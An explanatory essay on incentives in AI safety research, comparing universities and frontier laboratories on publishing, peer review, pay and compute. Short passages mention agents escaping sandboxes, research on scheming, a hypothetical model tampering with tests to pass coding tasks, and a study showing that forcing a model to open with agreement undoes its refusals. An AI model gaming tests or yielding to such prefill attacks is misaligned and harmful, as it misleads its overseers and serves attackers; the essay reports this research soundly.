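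Long engineering projects suffer because academics get credit for papers and not for software. Houssard describes academic researchers as using code as a means to a publication, whereas in industry people build reputations on the code itself. Studies he cites from several fields found that the code academics share is mostly poorly maintained and often doesn't run. For example, a professor's group might build a tool for testing whether AI agents can escape from a locked-down computer, and publish a paper on the first version. Keeping the tool working for the next three years, as the agents and operating systems change, may help hundreds of other researchers but doesn't lead to a second paper. It does bring in citations, which for a widely used tool can be worth more than several ordinary papers.

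Universities give blog posts the least credit, though many alignment researchers publish first, or only, on LessWrong, an online forum where they can get detailed comments within days. A tenure committee will generally ignore such a post unless an outside letter explains why it mattered. The one partial exception is ICLR, which reviews blog posts in a separate track and lets researchers present accepted posts as posters. Researchers may not use the track to promote their own or their laboratory's earlier papers, so it suits a critique or replication of someone else's result better than a new research agenda.

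### The dispute over rigour and easy problems

Safety researchers outside universities often complain that academics choose the part of a problem that will produce a paper by the next deadline. For instance, an academic studying whether a model would deceive its developers might train a small model to tell one particular lie and then build a detector for it. That takes four months and gives a clean graph. People want to know whether the detector would work on a capable model that had learned to deceive on its own, but finding out may take years or produce nothing publishable.

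Academics who work on safety reply that outsiders overstate how much of this work is unpublishable. They say reviewers respect novel ideas, but authors have to justify each claim and explain their ideas to people who don't share their assumptions, which improves the work. An argument about whether AI systems will be "optimisers" can go on for years because the participants mean different things by the word. A definition or a well-described experiment forces them to find out whether they disagree. These academics consider small problems a good place to start, since nobody can build a detector for sophisticated deception before building one for simple lies.

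The weakness in this reply is that the harm done by demanding rigour is hard to see. People can list the results that demanding reviewers improved, but not the ideas that researchers dropped because they couldn't yet make them precise. Some of the same academics concede that computer science is too dismissive of speculative work and overvalues new algorithms relative to careful study of how existing systems fail. A sensible rule is to tolerate loose arguments when an idea is new, and to insist on definitions and experiments once a large literature exists and researchers are misunderstanding each other. Conference reviewers apply roughly the stricter standard to all papers, including those that introduce new ideas.

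Nobody seems to have measured how publication pressure affects the choice of topics in AI safety, so the evidence has to come from other fields. Giorgio Tripodi and colleagues (2025) followed more than 12,000 American professors in 15 disciplines. The professors' output rose steeply on the tenure track and peaked just before tenure. Afterwards they did more novel work, and fewer of their papers became highly cited. This is consistent with the tenure clock discouraging risk, although professors also change in other ways as they age and their groups grow.

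Pierre Azoulay and colleagues (2011) studied biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which commits money for longer than most government grants and tolerates early failure. These biologists produced far more highly cited papers than similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary federal grants, but also more flops. Some of the gap may come from selection, because the institute picks outstanding people, though Azoulay's team tried hard to match the two groups.

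Industry also pushes researchers toward a few topics. Houssard cites several studies that found AI research narrowing to fewer tasks and methods, especially where companies take part. In his own sample of about 9,000 AI papers with public code, teams that mixed academics and company staff chose questions closer to those of the companies, and their papers and code were more successful. An assistant professor who wants citations therefore has a reason to follow industry's agenda, regardless of how many papers she needs.

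### Peer review in 2025 and 2026

The academic side of this dispute depends on careful reviewing, and reviewers are overloaded. ICLR needed 76,139 reviews from 18,054 unpaid reviewers for its 2026 conference, an average of more than four each. Some reviewers used a language model to write their reviews. ICLR (2025) asked authors who received reviews full of invented references or false claims to report them with evidence. It later ran two detection programs on every review and alerted area chairs when both classified a review as entirely machine-written.

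ICLR found many submissions that cited papers that don't exist. Its checking software raised many false alarms, for example over titles that authors had translated into English, so ICLR rejected a flagged paper only after at least three people had looked at it.

During the discussion period, somebody exploited a flaw in OpenReview, the website ICLR uses for reviewing, and released the names of authors and reviewers for a large share of the submissions. Reports of threats, harassment and attempted collusion followed. ICLR reset every score to its value before the authors had replied, froze the discussions and gave each paper a new area chair, who had to guess how the discussion would have ended. ICLR says the overall relation between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to earlier years, but an author who had just persuaded a sceptical reviewer could still have lost out.

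Conferences have responded with penalties and limits. ICML may now reject all of a negligent reviewer's papers, and NeurIPS has adopted a similar sanction for gross negligence. For 2027, ICLR allows 20 submissions per author, but only one from anyone who has never published at a major AI conference. The limit of 20 affects only the most prolific authors, but a newcomer from physics or philosophy who has finished two safety projects, for example, will be able to submit only one. ICLR's call for papers tells experienced authors that it wants their "slow science" rather than the kind of project they can now finish in half the time. A tenured professor can follow that advice more easily than an assistant professor in her fourth year.

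### The case for more outside review

Transformer argues that AI safety needs more academic scrutiny despite these faults. The field built its own system of training, funding and self-publication because universities were slow and, until recently, mostly regarded concern about AI catastrophe as a fringe view. As a result, a small group of people who know each other well, and often share funders, houses and friends, now judge much of each other's work. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, has asked safety researchers outside universities why they don't publish in the usual places. They told him that they already work with everyone they want to talk to, don't know how to write machine-learning papers, and are too busy.

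The article gives two examples of the problems this causes. Researchers in natural language processing, the older field that studies how computers handle text, complain that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering methods their field already had. A group of critics has compared research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with the attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language. They argue that committed researchers in both areas were prone to read too much into ambiguous behaviour. The critics take the risk of scheming seriously and want better experiments.

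Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also funds much of the research the article criticises, so any influence from the funding should make the verdict kinder. The article makes a persuasive case for reviewers who don't share the field's assumptions. Its case for conferences as they are now is weaker, because a tired reviewer using a language model provides little scrutiny. A safety group could get most of the benefit by posting a preprint and paying two sceptical outsiders to attack it. Few groups have a strong incentive to do this, whereas academics who want tenure have to face hostile reviewers.

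### What companies reward instead

A safety researcher at a frontier laboratory doesn't need to build a tenure case or plan around conference deadlines. She can spend two years on a system that monitors the company's own AI agents, and her manager will value it if it works, whether or not it leads to a paper. Replications and negative results can be useful too. If a published defence fails on the company's model, finding out early saves the company money, though other companies may never learn of the failure.

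Product launches set the deadlines for a researcher at a frontier laboratory. A test for dangerous capabilities can affect a launch only if it finishes beforehand, so a rough answer in three weeks is more useful than a careful one in six months. Choosing the rough answer is often right for the decision at hand, but it favours questions about the next model over questions that matter for all models.

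The largest difference from university work is that a researcher at a frontier laboratory needs permission to publish. Transformer reports that companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind tightened their publication rules from about 2022, as they began to sell products. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. He said that most comments from outside the research team concerned how a paper would look rather than whether it was right, and that people avoided projects they didn't expect to get cleared. According to a former OpenAI researcher, claims about how good AI will be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides.

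These are anonymous accounts of one company, and former employees may have grievances. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and now runs the Alignment Research Center, remembers being fairly well insulated from commercial pressure, though he suspects that would be harder today. Some internal review is also justified, because a paper that explains how to defeat a model's safeguards can help attackers. NeurIPS requires authors who expose a security flaw to follow the system owner's disclosure procedures.

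Anyone can still read the preprint of a professor's paper that NeurIPS rejects, but if a company refuses permission to publish a study, outsiders may never learn that it took place. They then can't tell whether the company's published safety results are typical of what its researchers found. Since researchers tend to publish less after moving to a company, more of the evidence becomes subject to company approval each time one leaves a university.

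## The pay gap between universities and AI companies

A new assistant professor of computing in the United States typically earns $128,000 for nine months of work. OpenAI advertises $295,000 to $500,000 a year, plus shares, for a researcher on its alignment team. A strong candidate with a PhD and a few good papers could plausibly get either job. She might also consider a nonprofit or a government institute, where base pay ranges from less than a professor's to about the same as OpenAI's.

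### What each employer pays

The professor's salary comes from *Faculty Salaries*, the pay chapter of the Computing Research Association's latest Taulbee Survey, which covers all of computing, not just AI safety. The figures for companies, nonprofits and government come from advertisements for safety jobs, including OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment* and Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*. All of these figures are base pay. Companies rarely publish total compensation, which also includes bonuses and the yearly value of shares or options, since California law requires employers to state a salary range in their advertisements but not the value of the shares.

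| Position | Base pay | Middle | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD student on a National Science Foundation fellowship | $37,000 | n/a | No |
| Postdoc in computing | $60,000–$74,000 | $66,504 | No |
| New assistant professor (nine months) | $117,000–$136,000 | $128,000 | No |
| Full professor (nine months) | $177,000–$238,000 | $203,943 | No |
| Research fellow at Anthropic | $3,850 a week for four months | n/a | No |
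| Technical staff at METR | $286,000–$503,000 | $394,500 | No |
| Researcher at the UK AI Security Institute | £65,000–£145,000 | £105,000 | No |
| Alignment researcher at OpenAI | $295,000–$500,000 | $397,500 | Yes |
| Alignment researcher at Anthropic | $350,000–$500,000 | $425,000 | Yes |

The ranges for postdocs and professors run from the 25th to the 75th percentile of departments, and their middle figure is the median. For the other ranges, the middle figure is the midpoint, which is a rough guide because one advertisement may cover both a recent graduate and a team leader. Pay also varies between safety teams at the same company. OpenAI offered $250,000 to $445,000 for an alignment science job in June 2026 and $380,000 to $500,000 for an agent safety job in September.

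A research fellowship is a paid, mentored placement that lasts a few months and is not part of a degree. Anthropic pays its fellows at a rate of about $200,000 a year, but a four-month fellow receives roughly $65,000 and then has to find another position.

American universities pay professors for nine months, and many professors add two months of summer salary from a grant or their start-up money. With those two months, a new assistant professor earns about $156,000 and the median full professor about $249,000. Private universities pay more, with a median of $147,000 for assistant professors in computer science, compared with $129,000 at public ones. At the 90th percentile of departments, full professors average $273,000 before summer pay. With two summer months they would earn about $334,000, which is within OpenAI's range, although most people take decades to reach that salary.

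Most employers of computer scientists pay far less than frontier laboratories. VnExpress' *Computer science PhD salaries projected to drop again in 2026* reports that 150 employers surveyed by the National Association of Colleges and Employers expected to pay new engineering PhDs an average of $117,375 in 2026, down 7.2% in a year, and new computer science PhDs only slightly more. A new assistant professor probably earns at least as much as that. Universities have a serious pay problem in the few fields where frontier laboratories recruit, including AI safety.

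A PhD isn't always necessary for the higher salary. OpenAI asks for a PhD or equivalent research experience, but Anthropic asks only for a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, and substantial engineering or research skills. For someone who could already get such a job, the main cost of a postdoc is the forgone salary. A postdoc of average length (27 months) pays about $150,000 in total at the median salary, while the same period at the middle of OpenAI's salary range pays nearly $900,000.

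### London, Brussels and the nonprofits

The gap is just as wide in London. The Alan Turing Institute (2026), Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised a research associate post, roughly postdoc level, at £45,505 to £51,465. Anthropic advertised alignment jobs there at £250,000 to £270,000, about five times as much, plus shares.

The AI Security Institute pays more than universities but less than AI companies. An advertisement for a *Cyber Security researcher* lists salaries for five levels of seniority, from £65,000–£75,000 at the lowest to £145,000 at the highest. Each salary combines ordinary civil service pay with a "technical talent allowance", and at the top level the allowance of £76,230 is larger than the base of £68,770. The institute also contributes 28.97% of base pay to a pension, worth about £20,000 a year at that level. Even with the pension, its best-paid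 researchers get about a third less than Anthropic's lowest advertised salary in London.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, compared base pay for senior technical jobs at several employers. The midpoint of the pay range is about $80,000 at the EU AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. It is about $150,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute, $270,000 at METR and $330,000 in the European offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Some company jobs pay more than $724,000, not counting shares.

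The company figures in these comparisons come from salaries that people reported on Glassdoor and Levels.fyi, and those who report may not be typical. European Commission staff pay an EU tax in place of national income tax, so the difference in take-home pay is probably smaller than the difference in salaries. But the gap is too large for either problem to explain it. The gap is even larger for policy staff, who earn about $60,000 at the UK institute and $245,000 at the companies, using the middle of each range. A policy researcher who chooses the institute gives up about three quarters of her base pay, compared with a little over half for a technical researcher.

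METR has raised its pay quickly, and the figure that Gardhouse and colleagues used is already out of date. In April 2025 METR advertised a job at $158,000 to $276,000. By March 2026 it was advertising *Member of Technical Staff, Research* at $250,000 to $450,000, and in August 2026 it offered $286,000 to $503,000. The middle of the range rose 82% in 16 months, though the jobs weren't identical. Anthropic's base pay hardly changed over a longer period. In 2024 it advertised *Research Engineer, Alignment Science* at $280,000 to $600,000, and the middle of that range is slightly above Anthropic's 2026 figure.

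METR's *Careers* page describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs", and the job advertisements support this. The remaining difference in pay is mostly shares, which a nonprofit doesn't have.

### Why shares are different from salary

A company usually grants a researcher shares when she joins, but she earns them gradually, a process called vesting. On a common four-year schedule, a $1.2 million grant gives her $300,000 of shares each year, and she keeps half if she leaves after two years. Many companies also set a "cliff" of up to a year, and a researcher who leaves before it ends gets no shares. Some companies grant options instead, which let her buy shares later at a fixed price. If that price is $50 and the shares are worth $40, the options are worth nothing unless the share price rises above $50.

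Employees of Google or Meta can sell vested shares on the stock exchange, except when company rules forbid trading. A private company's shares are not listed on an exchange, and the company can usually block a sale to an outsider, so employees have to wait until it arranges a sale to investors, goes public or is acquired. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares to investors in an arranged sale. But the company decides when such a sale takes place, who may take part and how much each person can sell.

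A private company can also use this control against people who leave. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign and said that the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI then dropped the terms and said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares. A safety researcher may one day want to warn the public about her employer, so this risk gives her a good reason to value private shares below their official price.

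The largest offers on record are mostly shares too. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that Altman was exaggerating and that only a few senior people had received such offers. The New York Times later reported that Meta had agreed to pay Matt Deitke, who had left a PhD at the University of Washington, about $250 million over four years. These press reports concern a handful of people whom Meta wanted to build more capable models. No comparable offer for safety work is publicly known, so the figures are a poor guide to what a safety researcher can expect.

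### What AI researchers earned from 2001 to 2021

Akcigit and colleagues used the Census data on 42,000 American AI researchers described earlier to measure what people actually earned, rather than what companies advertised. Their figures cover AI researchers in general and are in inflation-adjusted 2015 dollars.

In 2001 a researcher in industry needed to earn $595,000 to be in the top 1%, and one in academia needed $301,000. By 2021 the thresholds were $1.94 million and $392,000. The gap between them grew from $294,000 to about $1.55 million, a factor of 5.3, which the paper rounds to "fivefold". That figure describes growth in the gap, not the ratio of industry pay to academic pay. The ratio between the thresholds was also close to five in 2021, at 4.9, but it was only about two in 2001.

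For a successful researcher considering a move, the top 10% of AI researchers by pay is a more relevant comparison than the top 1%, which in industry is only a couple of hundred people, many of whom probably manage large teams. Between 2001 and 2021, the threshold for the top 10% rose from about $236,000 to $517,000 in industry, but only 1% in academia, from $183,500 to $185,700. A professor near the academic threshold could have earned about 30% more in industry in 2001 and nearly three times as much in 2021.

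The pay gap is larger for men than for women. From 2011 to 2021, men averaged $158,000 in industry and $93,000 in academia, a difference of $65,000. Women averaged $113,000 and $77,000, a difference of $36,000. These averages give little weight to very high earners. They also don't show whether women who moved gained less than men in similar jobs.

Average academic pay for AI researchers fell 22% after inflation. Professors' salaries didn't necessarily fall that much, because the average also includes PhD students and part-time teachers, whose share grew as the field expanded. Average faculty salaries across all subjects fell by less than 1% over the same period.

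People who leave universities may differ from those who stay, so Akcigit and colleagues compared people who moved from academia to industry with people who moved between academic employers, matching them by age, field and year. In the year of the move, the earnings of those who went to industry had risen 34% relative to the other group's. Three years later the relative gain was 63%, compared with 23% among scientists in all fields.

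The 63% is a difference in salary growth, so the people who left didn't necessarily end up earning 63% more than the others. Two years before moving, they earned about 37% less on average, which suggests that many were students or postdocs. Part of their gain may be the raise that anyone gets on finishing training. The comparison also leaves out people who returned to a university within four years, some of whom may have gained less.

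The data end in 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, and pay at the top has almost certainly risen since. They include shares once these count as wages, but not unexercised options or later gains on shares a researcher keeps. The current gap in total compensation is therefore probably larger than the paper's figures, at least at the top.

### Five years in each job

The table compares two people who finish their training at the same time. One becomes an assistant professor at the median starting salary and adds two months of summer pay each year. The other joins a frontier laboratory at the middle of OpenAI's salary range, with shares worth $1.2 million that vest evenly over four years. The $1.2 million is an assumption, because companies don't publish the size of their share grants. The table leaves out raises, bonuses, later grants and tax.

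| Total over five years | Assistant professor | Laboratory researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $640,000 | $1,988,000 |
| Summer pay | $142,000 | n/a |
| Total without shares | $782,000 | $1,988,000 |
| Shares at their original value | n/a | $1,200,000 |
| Total with shares | $782,000 | $3,188,000 |

The laboratory researcher earns about 2.5 times as much without shares, a difference of $1.2 million, and about four times as much with them, a difference of $2.4 million. Her total falls to about $2.6 million if the shares lose half their value and rises to $5.6 million if their value triples. If she can't sell them, she has a salary of $397,500 and an asset of uncertain value.

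Progressive taxes narrow the pay gap, and so does cheaper housing if the professor lives in Pittsburgh and the researcher in San Francisco, but neither comes close to closing it. Even at $295,000, the bottom of OpenAI's range, five years of salary comes to nearly $1.5 million, almost twice the professor's total.

After five years the professor may soon have tenure, whereas OpenAI's advertisement describes its job as "at-will", so the company can end it at any time. But an extra $1.2 million would cover many years of living costs, and a researcher who saved most of it could be as secure as a tenured professor.

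### Why some researchers accept less

Economists explain part of such gaps with compensating differentials, an idea that goes back to Adam Smith. People care about more than money, so an employer with an unpleasant job has to pay extra, while one with an attractive job can pay less and still fill it. Suppose a researcher puts a yearly money value, V, on everything about a job except its pay. If W is her pay, she chooses the university when

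W(university) + V(university) ≥ W(company) + V(company)

In the five-year example, the professor earns about $156,000 a year and the laboratory researcher earns $397,500, not counting shares. Someone with both offers therefore takes the university job only if she values its freedom, security and students at least $241,000 a year more than the non-financial benefits of the company job.

If a university has one job and a hundred people could do it, only one of them needs to value the job enough to accept the lower salary. The pay gap is therefore weak evidence of what the typical researcher prefers. When a university needs to fill several posts in the same field, it also has to persuade people who care less about academic life, and its low salary becomes a bigger problem.

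The pay that researchers give up for freedom is hard to measure because the best scientists tend to get more of both. For example, suppose Ana can earn $120,000 at a company that forbids publishing or $100,000 at one that allows it, while Ben, who has a weaker record, can earn $80,000 or $65,000. If Ana takes the job that allows publishing and Ben takes the one that doesn't, a comparison of their salaries would show the researcher who can publish earning $20,000 more, even though both were offered 17% to 19% less for the job that allows publishing.

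Scott Stern solved this problem in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) by surveying biologists who were finishing postdocs and had several job offers. He compared each person's offers with one another, so differences in ability could not distort the result. Offers from employers that let scientists publish and take part in open research paid roughly 25% less than the same person's other offers. When he compared offers across people, the discount disappeared, as it does with Ana and Ben.

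The method is clever, but the sample was small and the biologists were choosing jobs in the 1990s. Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach later asked PhD students in science and engineering how much extra pay they would want for an industry job that didn't allow publishing (*Not All Scientists Pay to Be Scientists*, 2014). Their answers varied widely, so an average discount can hide the difference between students who would give up a lot of pay to publish and those who hardly care.

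If Stern's 25% figure applied to AI safety, a researcher who could earn $397,500 at a company that forbids publishing would accept about $298,000 at an employer that allows it. A new professor earns about half that. The freedom to publish could therefore explain about 40% of the gap in base pay, and less of the gap once shares are included. The freedom to choose topics, the chance to supervise students and the prospect of tenure may account for some of the rest. Some researchers also object to working for a company that builds the systems they worry about, while others think they can do the most good at a company and would work there even for a lower salary.

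Many people at universities also never had a better offer. Frontier laboratories hire few safety researchers, and a theorist without strong engineering skills may not get past the interviews. We therefore can't conclude from a professor's salary that she gave up $241,000 a year. Researchers at the AI Security Institute may likewise be making a large sacrifice to work in government, but nobody can say how many are without knowing what offers they turned down.

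### What universities do in reply

A university's most direct response to an outside offer is a retention raise. The professor shows the offer to her dean, who matches part of it and may also reduce her teaching, add research money or find a job for her partner. This works best when the offer comes from another university, where the pay gap might be $30,000. A $50,000 raise is generous by academic standards, but it covers only about a fifth of the gap between a university salary and one at a frontier laboratory.

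The Computing Research Association's figures suggest that universities give their largest raises to people who move or threaten to. The median associate professor hired in 2025 earned $160,100, compared with $149,014 for associate professors overall. New full professors also earned about 5% more than full professors overall. Associate professors with eight or more years in the rank earned $146,050, while those with fewer years earned $151,794. The survey covers only 57 senior hires, however, and these differences may have other causes. Richer departments may do more of the hiring, and people who stay associate professors for long may have weaker research records. Still, professors who never look for another job seem likely to fall behind in pay.

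Named chairs are more durable. A donor gives the university a sum to invest, and the university spends a small part of it each year on the chair. At a spending rate of 4.5%, a gift of $4 million provides $180,000 a year, which can pay for a higher salary, a postdoc or computing time. But many universities use part of the money to replace salary they would have paid anyway, so the professor may gain far less than the full amount. Chairs also go mostly to senior researchers, while companies recruit heavily among younger ones.

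Universities also let professors earn money elsewhere. A common rule allows one day of consulting a week, or about 39 days in a nine-month academic year. A professor who charged $2,000 a day would earn $78,000 for those days, if she could find the clients and spare the time from her research. Akcigit and colleagues found that 9.9% of academic AI researchers had a second job outside universities between 2001 and 2016, and 11.5% between 2017 and 2021. The rate for scientists in general barely changed. The true figures are higher, because the data exclude most consulting, which is reported on a different tax form. Consulting for a frontier laboratory creates a conflict of interest for a professor who also evaluates its models.

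For students and postdocs, much of the extra money comes from outside the university. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, offers PhD fellowships in AI safety that cover tuition, a $40,000 stipend and $10,000 for research costs. Its postdoctoral fellowships pay $80,000, about 20% more than the median postdoc in computing. Professors can also top up a student's stipend from their own grants. An extra $10,000 matters to a student living on $37,000 and may keep her from taking a second job or quitting halfway, but it won't change the mind of a student with a $350,000 offer.

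Salary scales limit how much universities can pay. In Britain, most academics below professor are on a national pay scale, and heads of department have little freedom to deviate from it. American universities have more freedom, but many public ones publish individual salaries, so colleagues soon learn about a large raise. Computer scientists already earn much more than historians at the same university. If the dean doubles one professor's pay because she works on AI, others in her department will ask for more, and some will seek outside offers to strengthen their case.

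Raising pay for everyone would cost too much. The Taulbee Survey's salary data cover 1,551 assistant professors at American universities. Raising their pay from $156,000, including summer pay, to $397,500 would cost about $375 million a year before pensions and other benefits, and most of them don't work on AI safety. Raising pay only for safety researchers would cost far less, but universities would have to decide who counts as a safety researcher.

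The AI Security Institute's technical allowance partly solves the fairness problem, because it can double a salary without changing the pay scale for everyone else. A university could do something similar with donor money, and some endowed chairs already work this way. However, a three-year grant can't safely fund a permanent raise, because the university would have to cut the professor's pay or find the money itself when the grant ran out.

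## The gap in computing power and access to models

Academic researchers who accept a lower salary still need processing power for their experiments. AI researchers call this "compute" and measure it in chips, chip-hours or arithmetic operations. Frontier laboratories have far more of it than universities, and some researchers who leave for companies give this as a reason. Company staff can also study unreleased models, training data and internal logs, which a university can't get by buying more chips.

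### What academic researchers can use

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports a small survey that gives the clearest picture of the computing power available to academics. In April 2024, a group at Brown University used Twitter, Slack channels and word of mouth to ask AI researchers what hardware they could use for a project. Fifty people at 35 institutions answered, about 60% of them PhD students. The survey covered AI research in general, not safety.

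A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Better-equipped respondents had four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days, while a professor at a liberal arts college had four consumer graphics cards in a desktop computer. Only 10% had access to H100s, then Nvidia's newest data-centre chips. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their cluster at three out of five or lower. One said the wait for a free GPU could reach two or three days.

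Renting didn't fill the gap, since 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Buying chips is usually cheaper than renting them for a group that uses them heavily. A machine with eight A100s, the generation before the H100, cost less than $200,000 to buy and about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years.

Fifty volunteers are a weak sample, but a much larger set of papers supports the same conclusion. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. The median paper used four GPUs, while the mean was 46 because a few papers used far more. Most papers don't state their hardware, so the study also surveyed 229 first authors. Where both figures were available, 46% of these authors had used more GPUs than their paper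 stated and 15% had used fewer, so the true median may be somewhat higher.

The Brown group also estimated how long an academic would need on such hardware to train each model in Pythia, a family of language models built for research. The original developers had trained the version with 1 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 64 GPUs in three days. On four A100s with default settings, the same job would take 41 days. The group tried up to 22 combinations of memory-saving techniques on each machine, and the best one cut this time to 18 days. The 6.9-billion-parameter version would take about a month on a machine with eight H100s, which cost about $250,000. The group extrapolated these times from a few training steps, so a real run with crashes and restarts would take longer.

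Allen and Taufer's article from November 2026 relies on the 2024 survey, so there is no good measure of what academics have now. Newer chips have presumably reached more of them. But Allen and Taufer cite a doubling time of roughly five months for the compute used to train notable AI models. At that rate, it grew 64-fold in the 30 months after the survey, and a group with four GPUs in April 2024 would need 256 of the same kind to keep up. Companies produced nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024, and Epoch AI found none from a university.

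### Four chips and a frontier model

Suppose a research group owns four H100s and runs them all year. At best, an H100 performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Assume that it achieves 40% of this, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the group gets

4 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 5 × 10²²

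operations a year. The table compares this with three models. The figures for GPT-4 and Grok-3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, are Epoch AI's estimates.

| Model | Operations to train it | Time on four H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | 1.3 × 10²² | about 3 months |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | about 400 years |
| Grok-3 (2025) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | about 9,000 years |

Other reasonable assumptions change the result only a little. Khandelwal and colleagues list a lower top speed for the H100, which would give 3.8 × 10²² operations a year and a training time of about 530 years for GPT-4. In their timings, however, four H100s would finish training the larger Pythia model in 69 days. At that rate, they would perform nearly 7 × 10²² operations a year and take about 290 years to train GPT-4.

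The group couldn't train GPT-4 however long it waited, because the model wouldn't fit in memory. The standard training method needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, and four H100s have 320 gigabytes in total, enough for roughly 20 billion parameters. Epoch AI's estimates also cover only the final training run, not the experiments before it. A laboratory would need about 6,500 H100s to finish a run of GPT-4's size in 90 days. The chips alone would cost nearly $200 million at the 2024 price of $30,000 each that Khandelwal and colleagues quote.

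### Which safety research needs this much compute

Very little safety research involves training a frontier model. The table sorts the main kinds of research by what they require, and the hardware column is only a rough guide.

| Kind of research | What it needs most | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Time to think | A laptop |
| Evaluation through a paid interface | Money for queries | None |
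| Interpretability | A model's parameters | 1–8 GPUs |
| Fine-tuning studies | A model's parameters, or a company's fine-tuning service | 1–8 GPUs |
| Oversight experiments | A strong model and a weaker supervisor | 0–8 GPUs |
| Training small models from scratch | Weeks of uninterrupted time | 4–64 GPUs |
| Training at frontier scale | A frontier laboratory's budget | Thousands of GPUs or more |

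A model's memory needs explain most of the hardware column. Running a model takes about two bytes of memory per parameter, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs 14 gigabytes and fits on a good consumer graphics card. One with 70 billion needs 140 gigabytes, or two H100s. The hardware needed to run a model is also enough for most interpretability work on it, such as training a probe on its activations. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples. Fine-tuning all the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model takes two H100s, but a common shortcut that trains only a small add-on can run on one card.

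Evaluators often don't need their own chips. They can send questions through an API, an interface that lets a customer's program use a company's model for a fee based on the amount of text. The postdoc in the earlier example has 300 pairs of scenarios, or 600 prompts. If she collected ten answers to each prompt from each of three models, she would have 18,000 answers. At 1,000 tokens (word fragments) per answer and an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, they would cost $270. Tests of AI agents are more expensive because each run can involve hours of work. Thirty tasks with fifty attempts each, at an assumed $15 per attempt, would cost $22,500, a serious expense for a group without a grant.

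Oversight experiments test whether a person or a weak model can supervise a stronger model. For example, two copies of a strong model might argue opposite sides of a question while a weaker model judges. The main expense is API fees, plus wages if the judges are people.

In 2025, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues at Princeton and Google DeepMind showed how much researchers can learn from a small model. To find out why a chatbot's safety training is so easy to undo, they compared open models of about 7 billion parameters before and after that training. The two versions differed mainly in the first few tokens of an answer. The training had mostly taught the models to open with a refusal. If an attacker forced a model to begin with a few words of agreement instead, it often went on to give the harmful answer. The paper won an outstanding paper award at ICLR, and another group could repeat its main experiments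 on a typical academic machine.

Some questions need a frontier laboratory's resources. Suppose a frontier model cheats on programming tasks by tampering with the tests. An outsider can show that the released model does this, but finding out which part of its training caused it requires repeating that stage of training without the suspect tasks and comparing the results. Even if the stage took only a tenth of the computation used to train GPT-4, repeating it once on four H100 GPUs would take 40 years. The outsider would also need the tasks and a copy of the model from before that stage, and the company normally keeps both private.

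An effect in a 7-billion-parameter model may vanish or reverse in one a hundred times larger, and a group with four GPUs can't check whether it does. Khandelwal and colleagues give an example from computer vision of what the field loses when few people can afford controlled training experiments. Researchers first credited the success of CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model that links images to text, to its training objective. Better-controlled experiments showed only later that they had given the objective too much credit.

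Hao and colleagues found that papers on training models from scratch used significantly more GPUs than papers on fine-tuning or running them. The median number of GPUs was lower for security research, which includes work on hostile inputs, than for other topics, though the difference could be due to chance. Academics choose projects that they can finish with the chips they have, and experiments that needed more never became papers, so these findings don't show that four GPUs are enough.

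Groups with more compute also get more citations in these data, particularly when Hao and colleagues measured total processing speed instead of the number of chips. But rich universities have both famous professors and fast machines, and the study can't separate their effects. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on papers at the leading language-processing conferences.

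### What only company staff can see

Even with unlimited compute, a professor would lack several things that a safety researcher at a frontier laboratory uses every week. The most basic is the weights, or parameters, of the laboratory's best models. Without them, she can ask a model questions but can't examine its internal computations. She also can't search the training data, so if a model passes a safety test, she can't tell whether the test was in the data.

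Internal logs are just as valuable. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on Astra, then its newest model, after early evidence that it might have critical hacking capabilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the computing power used for training experiments on Astra-class models fell 59% in the following week. About 85% of the freed computing power went to other models, so the total hardly changed. This result matters to anyone who wants to slow down risky AI research, because it suggests that restricting one model mostly moves the work to others. Only OpenAI could have produced the result, and nobody outside the company can check it.

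Company researchers also get to work with models months before the public does, according to *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Chandar and Frazier, 2026). Chandar and Frazier are academics arguing for staying in universities, but the claim is plausible, since companies have to train and test a model before they release it. With early access, a safety researcher at a company can find a problem while there is still time to fix it.

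The newest difference is in the AI agents that company researchers use to write code and run experiments. OpenAI says that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight-hour workday of human labour, or about 25 hours of agent time per person per day, with many agents running at once. Before June, agents worked less in total than people did. The median researcher used more than $600 of model time a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

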